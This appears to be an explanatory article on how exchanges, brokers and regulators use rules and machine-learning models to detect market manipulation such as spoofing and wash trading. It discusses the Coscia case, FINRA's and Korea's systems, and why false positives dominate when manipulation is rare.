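# Automated detection of market manipulation: alerts, human escalation and the cost of false positives

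## What counts as market manipulation, and who watches for it?

Market manipulation is conduct that gives others in a market a false picture of supply, demand or price, usually so that the manipulator can buy at a lower price or sell at a higher one than an honest market would allow. Exchanges, brokers and regulators look for it with software that searches order and trade records for suspicious patterns and raises an alert when it finds one. An alert means that some trading needs further analysis. It is far from a finding of wrongdoing, because most trading is legitimate and a good deal of legitimate trading looks like manipulation.

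### The order book and how people abuse it

Most of the patterns are easiest to follow in an order book, which lists the unexecuted buy and sell orders for an instrument, ranked by price. Here is a small one for a share that trades at about ten dollars.

| Price | Shares wanted (buy orders) | Shares on offer (sell orders) |
|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | | 500 |
| $10.03 | | 400 |
| $10.02 | | 300 |
| $10.00 | 300 | |
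| $9.99 | 400 | |
| $9.98 | 500 | |

The most anyone will pay is $10.00 and the least anyone will accept is $10.02. A buyer who wants 500 shares at once gets 300 at $10.02 and pays $10.03 for the other 200. The order book has 1,200 shares on each side, so it gives no indication of where the price will go next.

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose a trader has 100 shares that she could sell immediately at $10.00, but she wants $10.01. She posts a sell order for 100 at $10.01, then buy orders for 2,000 shares each at $9.99, $9.98 and $9.97. Visible demand jumps from 1,200 shares to 7,200, against 1,300 on offer. Other traders, or their programs, respond to this apparent sign of a price rise, and one buys her shares at $10.01. She then cancels the orders for 6,000 shares. Those orders were unlikely to trade, because anyone selling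 would first have filled the genuine buy orders for 300 shares at $10.00. Traders often call this layering when the false orders sit at several prices, as they do here. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016), which lists manipulative practices, uses a single description for both terms.

She has made one extra dollar, so the trick is only worthwhile if it is repeated many times. Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, had a programmer automate it in 2011. The appeal judge, Ripple (2017), described one round in copper futures in *USA v. Michael Coscia*. Coscia sold five contracts while large buy orders at rising prices pushed the market up to his price. He then posted sell orders for 184 contracts and bought five back one price step lower. The round took about two-thirds of a second, and he made $1.4 million by repeating the trick tens of thousands of times.

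In a wash trade nothing really changes hands. Our trader offers 100 shares at $10.01 from one account and buys them with another. The public record now contains a sale at $10.01, and her total holding is what it was before. Fifty repetitions make a sleepy share look busy. Some customers have a duller motive, which is to collect the rebates that exchanges pay for supplying orders, according to the FINRA *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). (FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the body through which US brokers regulate themselves.)

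Marking the close means trading to move the closing price, which funds and derivatives use as a reference. Someone who buys 1,200 shares from the book above in the last seconds of the day takes every sell order in it and leaves a last price of $10.04. The shares cost about $26 more than they would at the $10.01 midpoint. But if the buyer also holds a derivative that pays out on 100,000 shares at the closing price, the extra three cents are worth $3,000. Where an auction sets the reference price, the trader can enter large orders a few minutes beforehand and cancel them seconds before the book freezes. The Commission's list includes this variant too.

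In a pump-and-dump, the manipulator buys a cheap, thinly traded share, promotes it or bids up its price, and sells to the people who follow. In schemes that FINRA staff saw in 2024 and 2025, the organisers secretly controlled accounts in other people's names and used them to help take a small company public. Much of the company's tradable stock then passed to a few foreign accounts. Months later, the organisers lured victims into "investment clubs" on social media and told them when to buy and at what price. Some organisers also broke into strangers' brokerage accounts, sold the holdings and used the money to buy the target share. Because the club members' orders are genuine, software that flags the burst of buying may be flagging the victims.

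### Intent, effect and innocent look-alikes

Either the trader's intent or the trading's effect on the market separates manipulation from ordinary trading, and legal systems differ on which they stress. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, in the consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2024), starts with effect. An order counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it holds the price at an artificial level. This test doesn't require proof of motive, but traders have a defence if they show that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that a regulator has formally accepted. State of mind matters for some other conduct. For example, a person who spreads false information through the media is liable if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false.

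The US statute on spoofing in futures forbids "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Ripple explained that the trader must have that intent when placing the order. Many lawful orders also end in cancellation. A fill-or-kill order, for example, is canceled if the market can't fill it completely at once, but the person who sent it wanted the trade.

Nobody can observe intent directly, so the prosecutors in Coscia's case relied on circumstantial evidence. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the market filled 35.61% of his small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. His average order was about sixteen times the size of his average trade, while the ratio for other participants ranged from 0.91 to 2.64. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Surveillance software could have computed the fill rates and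 the size ratio from trading records, but it could not have found that request in them. The court held that no single item necessarily proved spoofing, but that together they were enough for a jury. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible set his apart. Any designer of a detector should take that argument seriously, although the 98% figure was Coscia's own and not a finding. In response, the court pointed to the intent requirement and to a program built to avoid filling its large orders.

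The argument failed for Coscia, but legitimate trading can look like manipulation. Market makers, firms that keep both a buy price and a sell price in the book and earn the gap between them, cancel most of the orders they place. Suppose one of them placed the order to buy 300 shares at $10.00 and the order to sell 300 at $10.02. If the wider market drops, $10.00 becomes too high a price to pay, and the firm must cancel its buy order before a faster trader sells to it. Citadel Securities makes this case for frequent cancelling in *Why Restricting Cancel Rates Can Increase Bid Ask Spreads* (2021). The firm is a large market maker with an interest in the matter, but its reasoning is sound, and official figures at least confirm that quick cancelling is normal. In the *Conditional Frequency* data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, about 76% of cancellations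 in large US stocks in the last quarter of 2025 came within one second of the order, and 27% within a thousandth of a second.

So the speed of a trader's cancellations is informative only when compared with what is normal for similar traders in similar markets. It counted against Coscia because fewer than 1% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. A rule that flagged every sub-second cancellation in large US stocks today would flag most cancellations.

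Arbitrage can also look like manipulation. If a share costs $10.02 and a future on it sells for $10.10, an arbitrageur buys the share, sells the future and keeps what remains of the eight cents after costs. In the share market alone, this appears as a burst of buying that lifts the price, by somebody with a position in a related derivative. That sounds much like cross-product manipulation, which the Commission's list describes as trading in one instrument to push the price of a related one to an improper level. The economics usually differ, because the arbitrageur profits from a price gap that existed before the first trade, and the trading narrows it. A manipulator who buys the share to lift its price would normally want to own the derivative, not to have sold it. Telling the two apart therefore requires seeing both sides of the position.

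### Who sees what, and what they can do about it

No single watcher sees all the evidence. A broker has the customer's name, account-opening documents, movements of money and every order the customer sends through that firm, but it cannot see what the same person does through another broker. In the EU, a broker that reasonably suspects manipulation must notify the regulator without delay. In the US, FINRA rules require firms to review trades in their own and their staff's accounts and to investigate suspicious ones promptly. FINRA examiners also fault firms for monitoring customers poorly. A broker can refuse orders, restrict an account or close it, which can be the quickest penalty a customer faces.

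A trading venue has a record of every order and cancellation its members send it. These records allowed a compliance director at Intercontinental Exchange to testify that Coscia's small orders there were about a hundred times more likely to trade than his large ones. A venue usually can't see trading in the same share elsewhere, and often doesn't know who is trading through a member firm. EU rules published on EUR-Lex require EU venues to detect and report suspicious orders, as brokers must. A venue can also discipline its members under its own rulebook.

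FINRA watches trading across venues. Its head of complex investigations told a congressional subcommittee that its systems monitor a little under a trillion market events a day (Smith, 2026, *Statement of Bryan Smith*). But FINRA can discipline only its roughly 3,300 member firms and the individuals associated with them, so it has to refer cases involving other suspects, such as outside investors or fraud rings abroad. In 2024, it referred more than 1,300 fraud and insider-trading cases to the SEC and other agencies.

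Government regulators have the strongest powers, though their data has gaps too. The main US source is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that follows each order in shares and listed options from origin to execution or cancellation across all venues. FINRA and the exchanges also use it. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the trail no longer has to collect customers' names. An identifier still links each customer's orders across brokers, but an investigator must ask a broker who the customer is. The older "blue sheet" system supplies names, but only for executed trades, so it is a poor tool for detecting spoofing, where the evidence is in the cancellations. The trail doesn't cover futures, so it holds only one leg of the arbitrage described above. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the database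 from the exchanges and FINRA. Firms would keep reporting substantially the same information, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*.

In Europe the gap is between countries. EU law gave regulators of trading venues with significant cross-border business until 5 June 2026 to set up a system for exchanging order data on shares, and until June 2028 to add bonds and futures.

EUR-Lex lists the minimum powers that regulators must have in every EU member state, including requesting a freeze on assets, ordering a temporary stop to a practice, temporarily banning someone from professional activity and referring a matter for criminal investigation. In the US, the SEC brings civil cases against manipulators in securities, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission does the same in futures, and the Department of Justice prosecutes them criminally.

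### From alert to sanction

These bodies act in sequence. Software raises an alert, using methods that range from fixed rules to machine learning. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or opens a case, collecting more records and perhaps asking the trader for an explanation. If the trading still looks suspicious, the case is escalated, or passed to someone with more evidence, expertise or authority. In the EU and the UK this is done through a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) to the regulator; in the US it is often done through a referral from FINRA or an exchange. The regulator investigates and may seek an interim restriction, which is a temporary ban or freeze before any final finding. A sanction, such as a fine or a long-term ban, follows only after a finding of wrongdoing. These steps carry different legal duties and standards of proof.

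A case can begin without an alert. In a 2025 pump-and-dump that Smith described, a brokerage firm contacted FINRA about unusual proceeds. FINRA referred the matter to the FBI and the Department of Justice, which seized over $200 million before indicting seven people. The money would probably have been gone if investigators had waited for a verdict, which can take years. Coscia traded in 2011, a grand jury indicted him in 2014, his trial began in 2015, and the appeal court upheld his conviction and three-year sentence in 2017. Such delays are the main argument for acting early, but doing so can harm innocent people.

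Four terms describe how well a detector performs, and an invented example is enough to define them. Of 1,000 trading episodes, 10 are manipulative. The software raises 40 alerts, 8 of which are for manipulative episodes.

- The base rate is the share of all monitored activity that is manipulative, here 1%.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of manipulative activity that the detector flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%.
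- Precision is the share of alerts that concern real manipulation, here 8 out of 40, or 20%.
- A false positive is an alert on trading that was not manipulative, and here there are 32.

Suppose one of those 32 concerns a market maker that withdrew its quotes on bad news. An analyst checks the time of the news and closes the alert, losing perhaps half an hour. The market maker may never hear of it. If its broker blocks the account instead, or a regulator has its money frozen, the firm suffers a wrongful restriction, which is a limit on trading or on access to money that falls on someone who did not manipulate the market. The firm may be unable to hedge what it holds, and it may lose clients before anyone clears it. Precision measures only how often alerts are right, so a detector with 20% precision might lead to no wrongful restrictions or to 32, depending on what people do with its alerts.

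## How does a surveillance system turn trading data into an alert?

A surveillance system collects and time-stamps raw messages from a trading venue, rebuilds the order book, and links accounts that belong to the same owner. It reduces each stretch of trading to a handful of measurements, called features, which a rule or a statistical model scores. The software groups related hits into one alert and attaches evidence for an analyst.

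### From messages to an order book

A venue's computer issues a message whenever somebody places, changes or cancels an order, and another for every trade. Surveillance software replays these messages in sequence to reconstruct the order book at any moment. For the spoofer in the previous section, three messages add her false buy orders, a fourth records her sale, and three more cancel the false orders. A list of the day's trades would show only the sale. Snapshots of the book taken every minute would probably miss the false orders too. If those orders stand for 0.4 seconds, the snapshots have about a 1-in-150 chance of catching each episode.

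Accurate timestamps matter as much as the messages themselves, because the evidence is the sequence of events. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lin and Yang, 2025) tests a detector on simulated spoofing in which the genuine order trades 10 to 20 milliseconds after the false orders begin to appear. If two venues' clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, the trade may seem to come before the false orders that prompted it, and a rule that expects the false orders first will miss the spoofing.

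At each event, the software describes the order book by the price and volume at the best few levels on each side. This takes 4 × *l* numbers for *l* levels, so Lin and Yang's five levels give twenty numbers per event. The amount of data is itself a difficulty. FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022), a podcast with two of its surveillance managers, reported a load of over 200 billion market events a day, and four years later the figure was close to a trillion.

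### Whose orders are they?

Trading records come sorted by account, and one person may have several. The wash trader in the previous section sells from one account and buys with another, so each account on its own shows an ordinary trade. A spoofer can likewise send the false orders through one broker and the genuine order through another.

Until October 2025 the Korea Exchange, which runs South Korea's stock market, monitored trading by account rather than by person, because it had no authority to process investors' personal data. *Government Approves Capital Market Rule Changes to Strengthen Response against Unfair Trading* (2025), a notice from the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, announced that from 28 October the exchange could process investors' resident registration numbers in pseudonymised form. This allowed it to group accounts by person. The commission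 expected the change to cut the number of surveillance targets by about 39%. If the targets were accounts before and people afterwards, that implies an average of about 1.6 accounts per person.

That forecast is about workload, and a smaller workload does not imply a smaller share of false positives. Grouping accounts removes duplicates, but it can also create new hits, because three accounts that each post 2,000 shares may all stay below a size threshold that their combined 6,000 shares would exceed. Grouping more clearly improves the evidence, since an analyst can establish at once that the buyer and the seller were the same person.

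In later figures, reported by 김 (2026) in *거래소 수수료 수입 6917억 급증…시장감시 인력은 9명 줄어*, the exchange's average time from first detection to referral had fallen from 8.2 months to 3.6, despite nine fewer surveillance staff. The exchange also introduced new software in February 2026 for reading online posts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the grouping. A registration number also cannot link accounts that a manipulator controls in other people's names. Linking those takes evidence of shared money or matching behaviour.

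### A spoofing rule, run on two traders

Once the software has matched orders to their owners, it can test them against a rule. The example rule below uses invented thresholds and produces a hit when a single owner meets all four conditions.

| Condition | Threshold | Spoofer | Honest market maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| New orders on one side, against what everyone else displays there | at least 3 times | 6,000 against 1,200 (5 times) | 4,500 against 1,200 (3.75 times) |
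| Share of those orders that the owner cancels within one second | at least 90% | 100%, after 0.4 seconds | 100%, after 0.3 seconds |
| A trade on the other side while the orders stand | yes | sells 100 at $10.01 | sells 200 at $10.02 |
| Repetitions in the same share in a day | at least 10 | 40 | 60 |

A market maker posts buy orders for 1,500 shares each at $10.00, $9.99 and $9.98, and sell orders of the same size at $10.02, $10.03 and $10.04. Another trader buys 500 shares at $10.02, 300 from orders placed earlier at that price and 200 from the market maker. Then a stock-index future drops. All three of the market maker's buy prices are now too high, so it cancels those orders, 4,500 shares in total, and posts new ones three cents lower. It might do this sixty times on a volatile day. Its trading meets every condition for an alert, but it misled nobody, because it was willing to buy at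 each of those prices until the market moved.

Changing the thresholds doesn't reliably separate the two traders. A time limit of 0.35 seconds would still flag the market maker but miss the spoofer. A size multiple of four would avoid flagging the market maker, but it would also miss any spoofer who posts 4,700 shares instead of 6,000.

A fifth condition, requiring an imbalance of at least five to one between buy and sell orders, could separate these two traders but would still catch some honest market making. The spoofer displays sixty times as much on the buy side as on the sell side, while the market maker displays about the same on both. But a market maker that has just sold most of its stock wants to buy more than it sells, and if it posts buy orders for 4,500 shares and sell orders for 500, it meets the new condition too. A longer record is more useful, because over a month some of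 an honest market maker's large orders will trade, whereas almost none of Coscia's did. Prices from the futures market also help, if the software has them, because they show the innocent reason for the market maker's cancellations.

The rule can also miss spoofing, which need not involve any large order. In Lin and Yang's simulation, the manipulator spreads 10 to 15 false orders over five price levels. Together they are five or six times the size of an average order, so each is smaller than average. A rule that examined orders one at a time would miss them, and in a heavily traded share even their total might fall well short of three times the displayed depth.

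### Calibration

An alert condition that orders be cancelled quickly excludes few traders in large US stocks, where most cancellations come within a second, but it might exclude nearly everyone in a thinly traded small-company share. Designers therefore tend to set thresholds for each instrument from its own recent history.

Neela (2026), in *AIMM-X*, gives a fully documented example that uses daily prices for 24 US shares and funds. For each one the program takes the mean and standard deviation of a measurement over the previous 20 trading days and computes

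z = (today's value − mean) / standard deviation.

A 4% fall gives a z-score of about −4 for a fund that usually moves 1% a day, but only about −0.8 for a share that usually moves 5%. The method is simple and easy to audit. Its weakness is that the 20-day baseline includes any manipulation that occurred in that period, so if somebody manipulates a share every day for a month, the manipulated trading will look normal.

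Comparing a trader with others of the same type avoids some of this. The prosecutors in Coscia's case compared his order sizes with those of other participants. A surveillance team can do this routinely by sorting traders into groups, such as market makers, investment funds and retail customers, and setting a threshold for each, for example one that 99% of market makers stay below. The groups have to be large enough to have a meaningful normal range, and somebody has to decide who belongs in which. A 99% threshold also flags the top 1% of a group even when nobody is manipulating the market.

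Traders rarely know which thresholds trigger an alert. In written interviews for *한국 알고리즘 트레이딩 규제의 기술혁신 및 안정성의 균형점 모색*, a study of Korean regulation, algorithmic traders complained about false positives and about thresholds that the authorities do not disclose. Disclosing the thresholds would help honest firms avoid crossing them, but manipulators already adapt to detectors and would do so faster if they knew the thresholds.

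### From hits to an alert

A rule that runs on every event can produce hundreds of hits for one piece of conduct. Sixty hits on one market maker in one share on one morning should reach the analyst as a single alert. Neela uses two thresholds to group hits. For each day, the program adds up three deviations (the size of the price move, the recent volatility, and public attention to the share) and opens a suspicious window when the total passes 3. It keeps the window open while the total stays above 2, tolerates short gaps, and discards windows of less than two days. If the totals on three successive days are 3.2, 2.6 and 3.1, this method gives one alert instead of the two that a single threshold of 3 would give.

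The program found 233 windows in 2024, or about ten per share or fund. This count shows how much work the program would create for analysts, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because Neela had no list of real manipulation to check it against and used artificial attention data. The threshold is also lower than it looks, because a day reaches the required total of 3 when each of the three measurements is one standard deviation above normal.

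The alert then needs evidence, because an analyst can't do much with a score alone. For the spoofing rule, the evidence is a timeline of the orders, cancellations and trades, a picture of the book before and after, and the owner's record in that share. Statistical models need an extra step to show what drove the score. A common method, SHAP, recomputes the score with different combinations of inputs present or absent to estimate how much each one contributed. An analyst might learn that unusual option prices account for 40% of an options alert's score, which shows her where to look but not who traded or why.

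Such a breakdown can also be less informative than it appears. Neela's program reports six factors for every window, but in the 2024 run the price move dominated and four of the others contributed little, so the explanation for most alerts was that the price had moved a lot.

### Models that learn from labelled cases

In supervised learning, engineers give a program examples that people have labelled as manipulative or ordinary, and it learns to tell them apart without hand-written conditions. The largest publicly described system of this kind belongs to FINRA, which by January 2022 had converted 11 of its rule-based patterns into eight deep-learning models. Deep-learning models are networks of many simple computing units, and training adjusts the connections between the units until the output matches the labels. FINRA's models are part of a manipulation-detection program that covers wash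 sales, marking the close, layering and spoofing.

According to C.K. Chow, who led the data scientists, the team switched from thinking in rules to thinking in pictures. They drew charts of trading in which an experienced analyst could recognise a suspicious pattern, and reasoned that an image-recognition network could learn to do the same. The analysts who review the output use the same kind of chart. The team had many labelled cases of some patterns but very few of others, so they searched for more or constructed them. They trained the first versions on older records because the Consolidated Audit Trail was not yet reliable enough. When they moved the models to the audit trail data, the outputs changed and they had to tune everything again.

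A network is harder to test than a rule. A programmer can check a rule by reading the code, but a network has no list of conditions to read, so the only way to find out whether it works is to test it on cases and keep monitoring it. FINRA staff review all the output, then add or remove training examples and retrain the models by hand. They don't review cases the models failed to flag, but tips from brokers and exchanges reveal some of these. Chow said that staff could now add these cases as training examples, whereas previously they had to work out how to rewrite a rule.

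*Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI*, a more recent account by FINRA's chief executive, Cook, confirms that many AI algorithms review hundreds of billions of events a day and that hits lead to an investigation or a referral. Neither account includes the number of alerts, their precision, or a comparison with the rules that the models replaced. FINRA's managers say that surveillance has become more efficient and more effective. They may be right, but FINRA hasn't given outsiders any figures to check this.

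### Models that look for the unusual

Anomaly detection doesn't need labelled examples of manipulation for training. The program learns what ordinary trading looks like and flags whatever differs. An isolation forest splits the data at random places and treats points that separate from the rest after only a few splits as unusual. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the training data and flags points outside it. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each observation and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar data well, so a large error suggests that the observation is unfamiliar. All three methods detect rare trading, much of which is legitimate.

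Chen and Hybinette (2026), in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, compared several such models on a real case. They used minute-by-minute prices for India's Bank Nifty index and its options from 2022 to 2024. The labels come from the Indian securities regulator's contested interim order against the trading firm Jane Street, which lists 18 days of alleged manipulation. The regulator says that on 15 of those days, aggressive trading in the index's component shares pushed the index up within minutes, which benefited large options positions, before the index fell back. The alleged conduct on the other three days was marking the close.

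The main new feature concerns an option's delta, which is the amount by which its price changes when the index moves by one point. Delta shifts quickly when somebody forces the index towards the price at which the option pays out. Chen and Hybinette average the last 15 readings of delta and measure how fast the average moves:

velocity = |average delta now − average delta at the previous reading| / minutes between the two.

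In hourly data, a ten-minute spike would look like a small bump. The models also use the option's price and its implied volatility, which is the amount of future movement implied by that price. The researchers trained the models on data from 2022, which contains no days listed by the regulator, and set the thresholds on data from 2023. They fixed the thresholds before testing on 209 trading days in 2024, ten of which the regulator had listed.

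| Model | Listed days found | Days flagged | Precision if every unlisted day was clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 10 of 10 | 41 | 24.4% |
| One-class support vector machine | 9 of 10 | 42 | 21.4% |
| Autoencoder that reads sequences | 9 of 10 | 47 | 19.2% |
| Isolation forest | 8 of 10 | 31 | 25.8% |
| Separate autoencoders for calm and volatile markets | 7 of 10 | 26 | 26.9% |

Picking 41 days at random would have found about two of the ten, so the autoencoder does better than chance. But with only ten days to find, a detector that catches three-quarters of such days in the long run would still catch all ten about once in 18 tries. The results also come from a single run, and an earlier development run with a somewhat different set-up gave different recall for individual models.

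The last row of the table shows a test of calibration by market conditions. The researchers sorted trading into four states, from calm to very volatile, and gave each its own model, hoping the program would stop flagging days that were only volatile. It flagged 15 fewer days but missed three of the listed ones, including the day with the highest delta velocity in two years. Manipulators may choose volatile days deliberately, which would explain part of the difficulty. In the regulator's worked example, the market had opened sharply lower on bad earnings news, so the buying resembled bargain-hunting. A detector adjusted to flag fewer volatile days is also less likely to catch manipulators who use those days as cover.

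Marking the close is harder still to find in public prices, which don't show moves that somebody prevented. On 10 July 2024 the index barely moved in its last hour. The autoencoders flagged the day, but the isolation forest and the one-class support vector machine missed it. The regulator's data, which identify the trader, show that the firm accounted for more than 35% of all trading in the relevant futures during that hour.

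Chen and Hybinette tried a related method on two thinly traded US shares from a 2026 SEC complaint against a trader named Harsh Patel. Ranking days by the speed of price moves alone worked hardly better than chance, because these shares often jump. A score based on the shape of the move, a rise over ten minutes and a reversal within five, did much better. It ranked a randomly chosen day of alleged manipulation above a randomly chosen other day 91% of the time for one share and 81% for the other. The SEC's claims in this case are also allegations, not findings.

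### Models that learn sequences and representations

In a spoofing episode, a trader places false orders, makes a real trade, and then cancels the false orders. Sequence models analyze such events together instead of scoring each one alone. Representation learning adds a first step, in which a network learns to compress the raw data into a short list of numbers that a simpler detector can use.

Lin and Yang combined the two for spoofing spread over several price levels. They took the orders in Cisco, Tesla and Intel on a single day, 2 January 2015, and injected artificial episodes. The training set had 1.24 million orders, of which 388 (0.03%) were manipulative. The test set had 66,524, of which 3,350 (5.04%) were. One network compresses the five-level book. A second combines the result with 13 conventional features, such as the average size of recent cancellations at the best price and the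 time since the last event, and reads 25 events at a time. In training, the second network minimises

(1 − α) × reconstruction error + α × contrastive loss.

The contrastive loss falls when the network gives similar descriptions to stretches of trading that share a label and different descriptions to stretches that don't. The weight α sets the balance. A one-class support vector machine then flags stretches that look abnormal.

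The baseline was the same kind of network, trained only to reconstruct its input. On the main metric, which averages precision over all levels of recall, the baseline scored 0.252 and the new method 0.675, while random guessing would score about 0.05 on this test set. Recall rose from 73% to 95% and precision from 24% to 40%. These figures imply that the new method flagged about 7.5% of the ordinary orders, which would be a large number in a real market.

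The comparison isn't quite fair, because the new method had 388 labelled examples and the baseline had none. Further experiments in the paper separate the effect of the labels from that of the five-level order book. Without the book, adding the labels raised the score from 0.260 to 0.508. Adding the compressed book then raised it to 0.675, whereas adding the raw book lowered it to 0.470. The labels therefore accounted for about 60% of the improvement. The deeper order-book data helped only after suitable compression, and it lowered the scores of two general-purpose networks, one of them from 0.609 to 0.105.

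### What missing labels do to accuracy figures

Confirmed cases of manipulation are scarce. The Korea Exchange referred 98 suspected cases to the regulator in 2025, of which only 16 were for price manipulation and most of the others involved inside information (세계일보, *거래소 적발 2025년 불공정거래 59.2% 미공개정보이용*, 2026). In the first two years of a new crypto law, the Korean authorities completed about 40 investigations and passed about 30 to criminal investigators (김, *코인 불법이익 못 뺀다" 디지털자산법에 '계좌 지급정지·신고포상금' 도입 검토*, 2026). That is little data for training a neural network, and these cases are still only suspected manipulation.

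Researchers who create artificial manipulation can generate as many labelled examples as they like, but this limits what their tests can show. Real spoofing works only because other people react to it, whereas the traders in Lin and Yang's data made their decisions in 2015 without seeing the injected orders. The training and test episodes were also generated by the same method, with the same ranges for size and timing. A high score therefore shows that the network can recognise spoofing generated that way, but how well it would detect a spoofer who waits three seconds instead of half a second is unknown. If someone was spoofing Tesla undetected on the morning the data covers, the test also counts those orders as ordinary.

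In real cases, the regulator's list of manipulated days may be incomplete. The Indian regulator began by examining the 30 most profitable days, so its list could easily omit a day with the same conduct but a smaller profit. The autoencoder flagged all ten listed days and 31 unlisted ones. Its precision was 24.4% if all 31 were clean and 49% if ten of them were manipulative, so Chen and Hybinette rightly call the lower figure a floor. Recall may instead be overstated, which is easier to overlook. It was measured only on days the regulator had already found, and a manipulated day that both the regulator and the model missed lowers neither recall nor precision.

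Chen and Hybinette offer weak evidence that the unlisted alerts may be undiscovered manipulation. When they used SHAP to divide each alert's score among the three inputs, the unlisted alerts had almost the same mix as the listed days, with a similarity of 0.99 out of 1. But they concede that many extreme days would have a similar mix, because there are only three inputs and none can be negative. The two highest-scoring unlisted days were also 4 and 5 June 2024, around the announcement of India's general-election results, when honest trading was likely to move prices sharply.

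Precision also depends on how common manipulation is in the test data. In a wider experiment on the SEC's complaint, where 31 of the 80 test days involved alleged manipulation, a similar model reached a precision of 52%, twice the Indian figure. Yet it was worse at telling days apart, since it flagged 57% of the other 49 days, compared with 16% of the unlisted days in the Indian test.

### Software that reads posts and messages

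Some of the best evidence of manipulation is written or spoken, such as Coscia's instructions to his programmer or the promotion of a pump-and-dump in chat groups and videos. Language models make it feasible to search large amounts of this material.

The Korea Exchange started using a system of this kind on 3 February 2026. According to the Financial Services Commission's *AI-driven Stock Market Monitoring System Adopted to Boost Early Response Capacity* (2026), it was trained on online posts, reports of spam text messages, YouTube videos and price data for shares that the exchange had already identified as potential targets. The software scores each listed share, and staff then check the high-scoring shares for suspicious trading. Korea's Financial Supervisory Service, which investigates crypto manipulation, added a similar function in August 2026. The new function transcribes speech in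 videos, and a generative model assesses whether the context suggests illegal promotion, as The Asia Business Daily's *Unfair Coin Trading, No More* reported.

Neither announcement gave error rates. The exchange's choice of labels also calls for some caution, because a model that learns from past suspicions will repeat the mistaken ones. The text alone is seldom enough to identify manipulation, since an enthusiast and a paid promoter may write the same post. The difference is that the promoter bought beforehand and sold to the readers. Only trading records can show that, which is a good reason to use the score only to decide where to look.

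### South Korea's crypto systems

The Financial Supervisory Service's other tools work on trading data. Asia Today's *AI로 수상한 거래 적발… 금감원, 가상자산 불공정거래 단속 고도화* reports that a program called ORBIT monitors the market before an investigation opens, and one called VISTA analyses the suspects' trades afterwards.

ORBIT collects prices, order books and trades every minute from five Korean exchanges and three foreign ones, and covers 1,942 tokens, according to TokenPost's *Seoul's Market Watchdog Turns to AI to Catch Crypto Manipulators* (2026). Minute-by-minute data can easily miss spoofing that lasts half a second, but they suit the schemes that Korean investigators have met most often. In a "racehorse" scheme, the manipulator concentrates buying at the moment when an exchange resets its daily ranking of price rises, so that the token ranks near the top and attracts other buyers. In a "pen" scheme,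 the manipulator pushes up the price while an exchange has suspended deposits and withdrawals, which keeps out sellers from elsewhere. The service opened six investigations on its own initiative in the first four months of 2026, compared with seven in all of 2025 and none in 2024. The increase is clear, but the real-time monitoring was finished only towards the end of those four months, and the investigations may not lead to cases.

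VISTA's first AI function, which the service announced in February 2026, looks for the periods in which a suspect manipulated the price. Investigators used to identify these periods by hand. The program divides the suspect's trading into every possible interval, from seconds to months, and calculates measures of abnormal trading for each (Jun, 2026, *Korea bolsters AI capabilities to tackle crypto market manipulation*). There can be hundreds of thousands of intervals (박, *금감원 "가상자산 불공정거래, AI 활용해 초단위로 탐지"*).

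The service tested the function on cases it had already investigated, and the program found suspicious intervals that the investigators had missed (권, in *선매수 후 유튜브 주식·코인 추천, “AI가 잡는다”*, briefly describes the test). This is plausible, since no human can check every interval. But a search of 200,000 intervals for a pattern that arises by chance once in 10,000 should turn up about 20 innocent ones. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone confirmed that the extra intervals were manipulative, and every test case involved people already under suspicion, so the test provides little evidence of how the program would treat an honest trader.

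The second function, added in spring 2026, is meant to detect accounts held in other people's names, which registration numbers can't reveal. It compares how accounts trade the same token, including the timing and method of their orders. One algorithm, UMAP, reduces up to hundreds of variables to between three and five, and another, HDBSCAN, groups the accounts. If a group contains a known suspect, the whole group comes under suspicion.

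In a test on three real manipulation cases, the software found every account that investigators already knew about, and in two of the cases it added others. TokenPost suggests that the extra accounts may belong to accomplices whom the investigators had overlooked. They may equally belong to strangers who used the same trading program, which would also make their orders similar in timing and method. Recall was good on these three cases, but precision is unknown until somebody traces the money behind the added accounts. The service acknowledged, in The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Enables Real-Time Monitoring and Analysis of Unfair Trading in Virtual Assets*, that the software still has trouble classifying small groups precisely, which is a problem because a wash trade needs only two accounts.

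## How sensitive should a detector be when manipulation is rare?

When manipulation is rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alerts, because a small error rate produces many errors across a huge amount of honest trading. A detector whose alerts are right 1% of the time can be worth running if each alert leads only to a quick check, but freezing somebody's account on every alert would be indefensible. The right sensitivity therefore depends on what people do with the alerts and how many they have time to read.

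### Precision from Bayes' rule

Three numbers determine a detector's precision: the base rate p, the recall r, and the false-positive rate f, which is the share of ordinary trading that the detector flags. Among N trading episodes, p × N are manipulative, and the detector flags r × p × N of them. The other (1 − p) × N are ordinary, and it flags f × (1 − p) × N of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives Bayes' rule, in which N cancels out:

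precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

Take an invented market with one million trading episodes, of which 100 are manipulative, and a detector with 90% recall.

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | about 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | about 90 | about 50% |

Better recall would hardly improve precision. If the detector with the 1% false-positive rate caught all 100 manipulative episodes, its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

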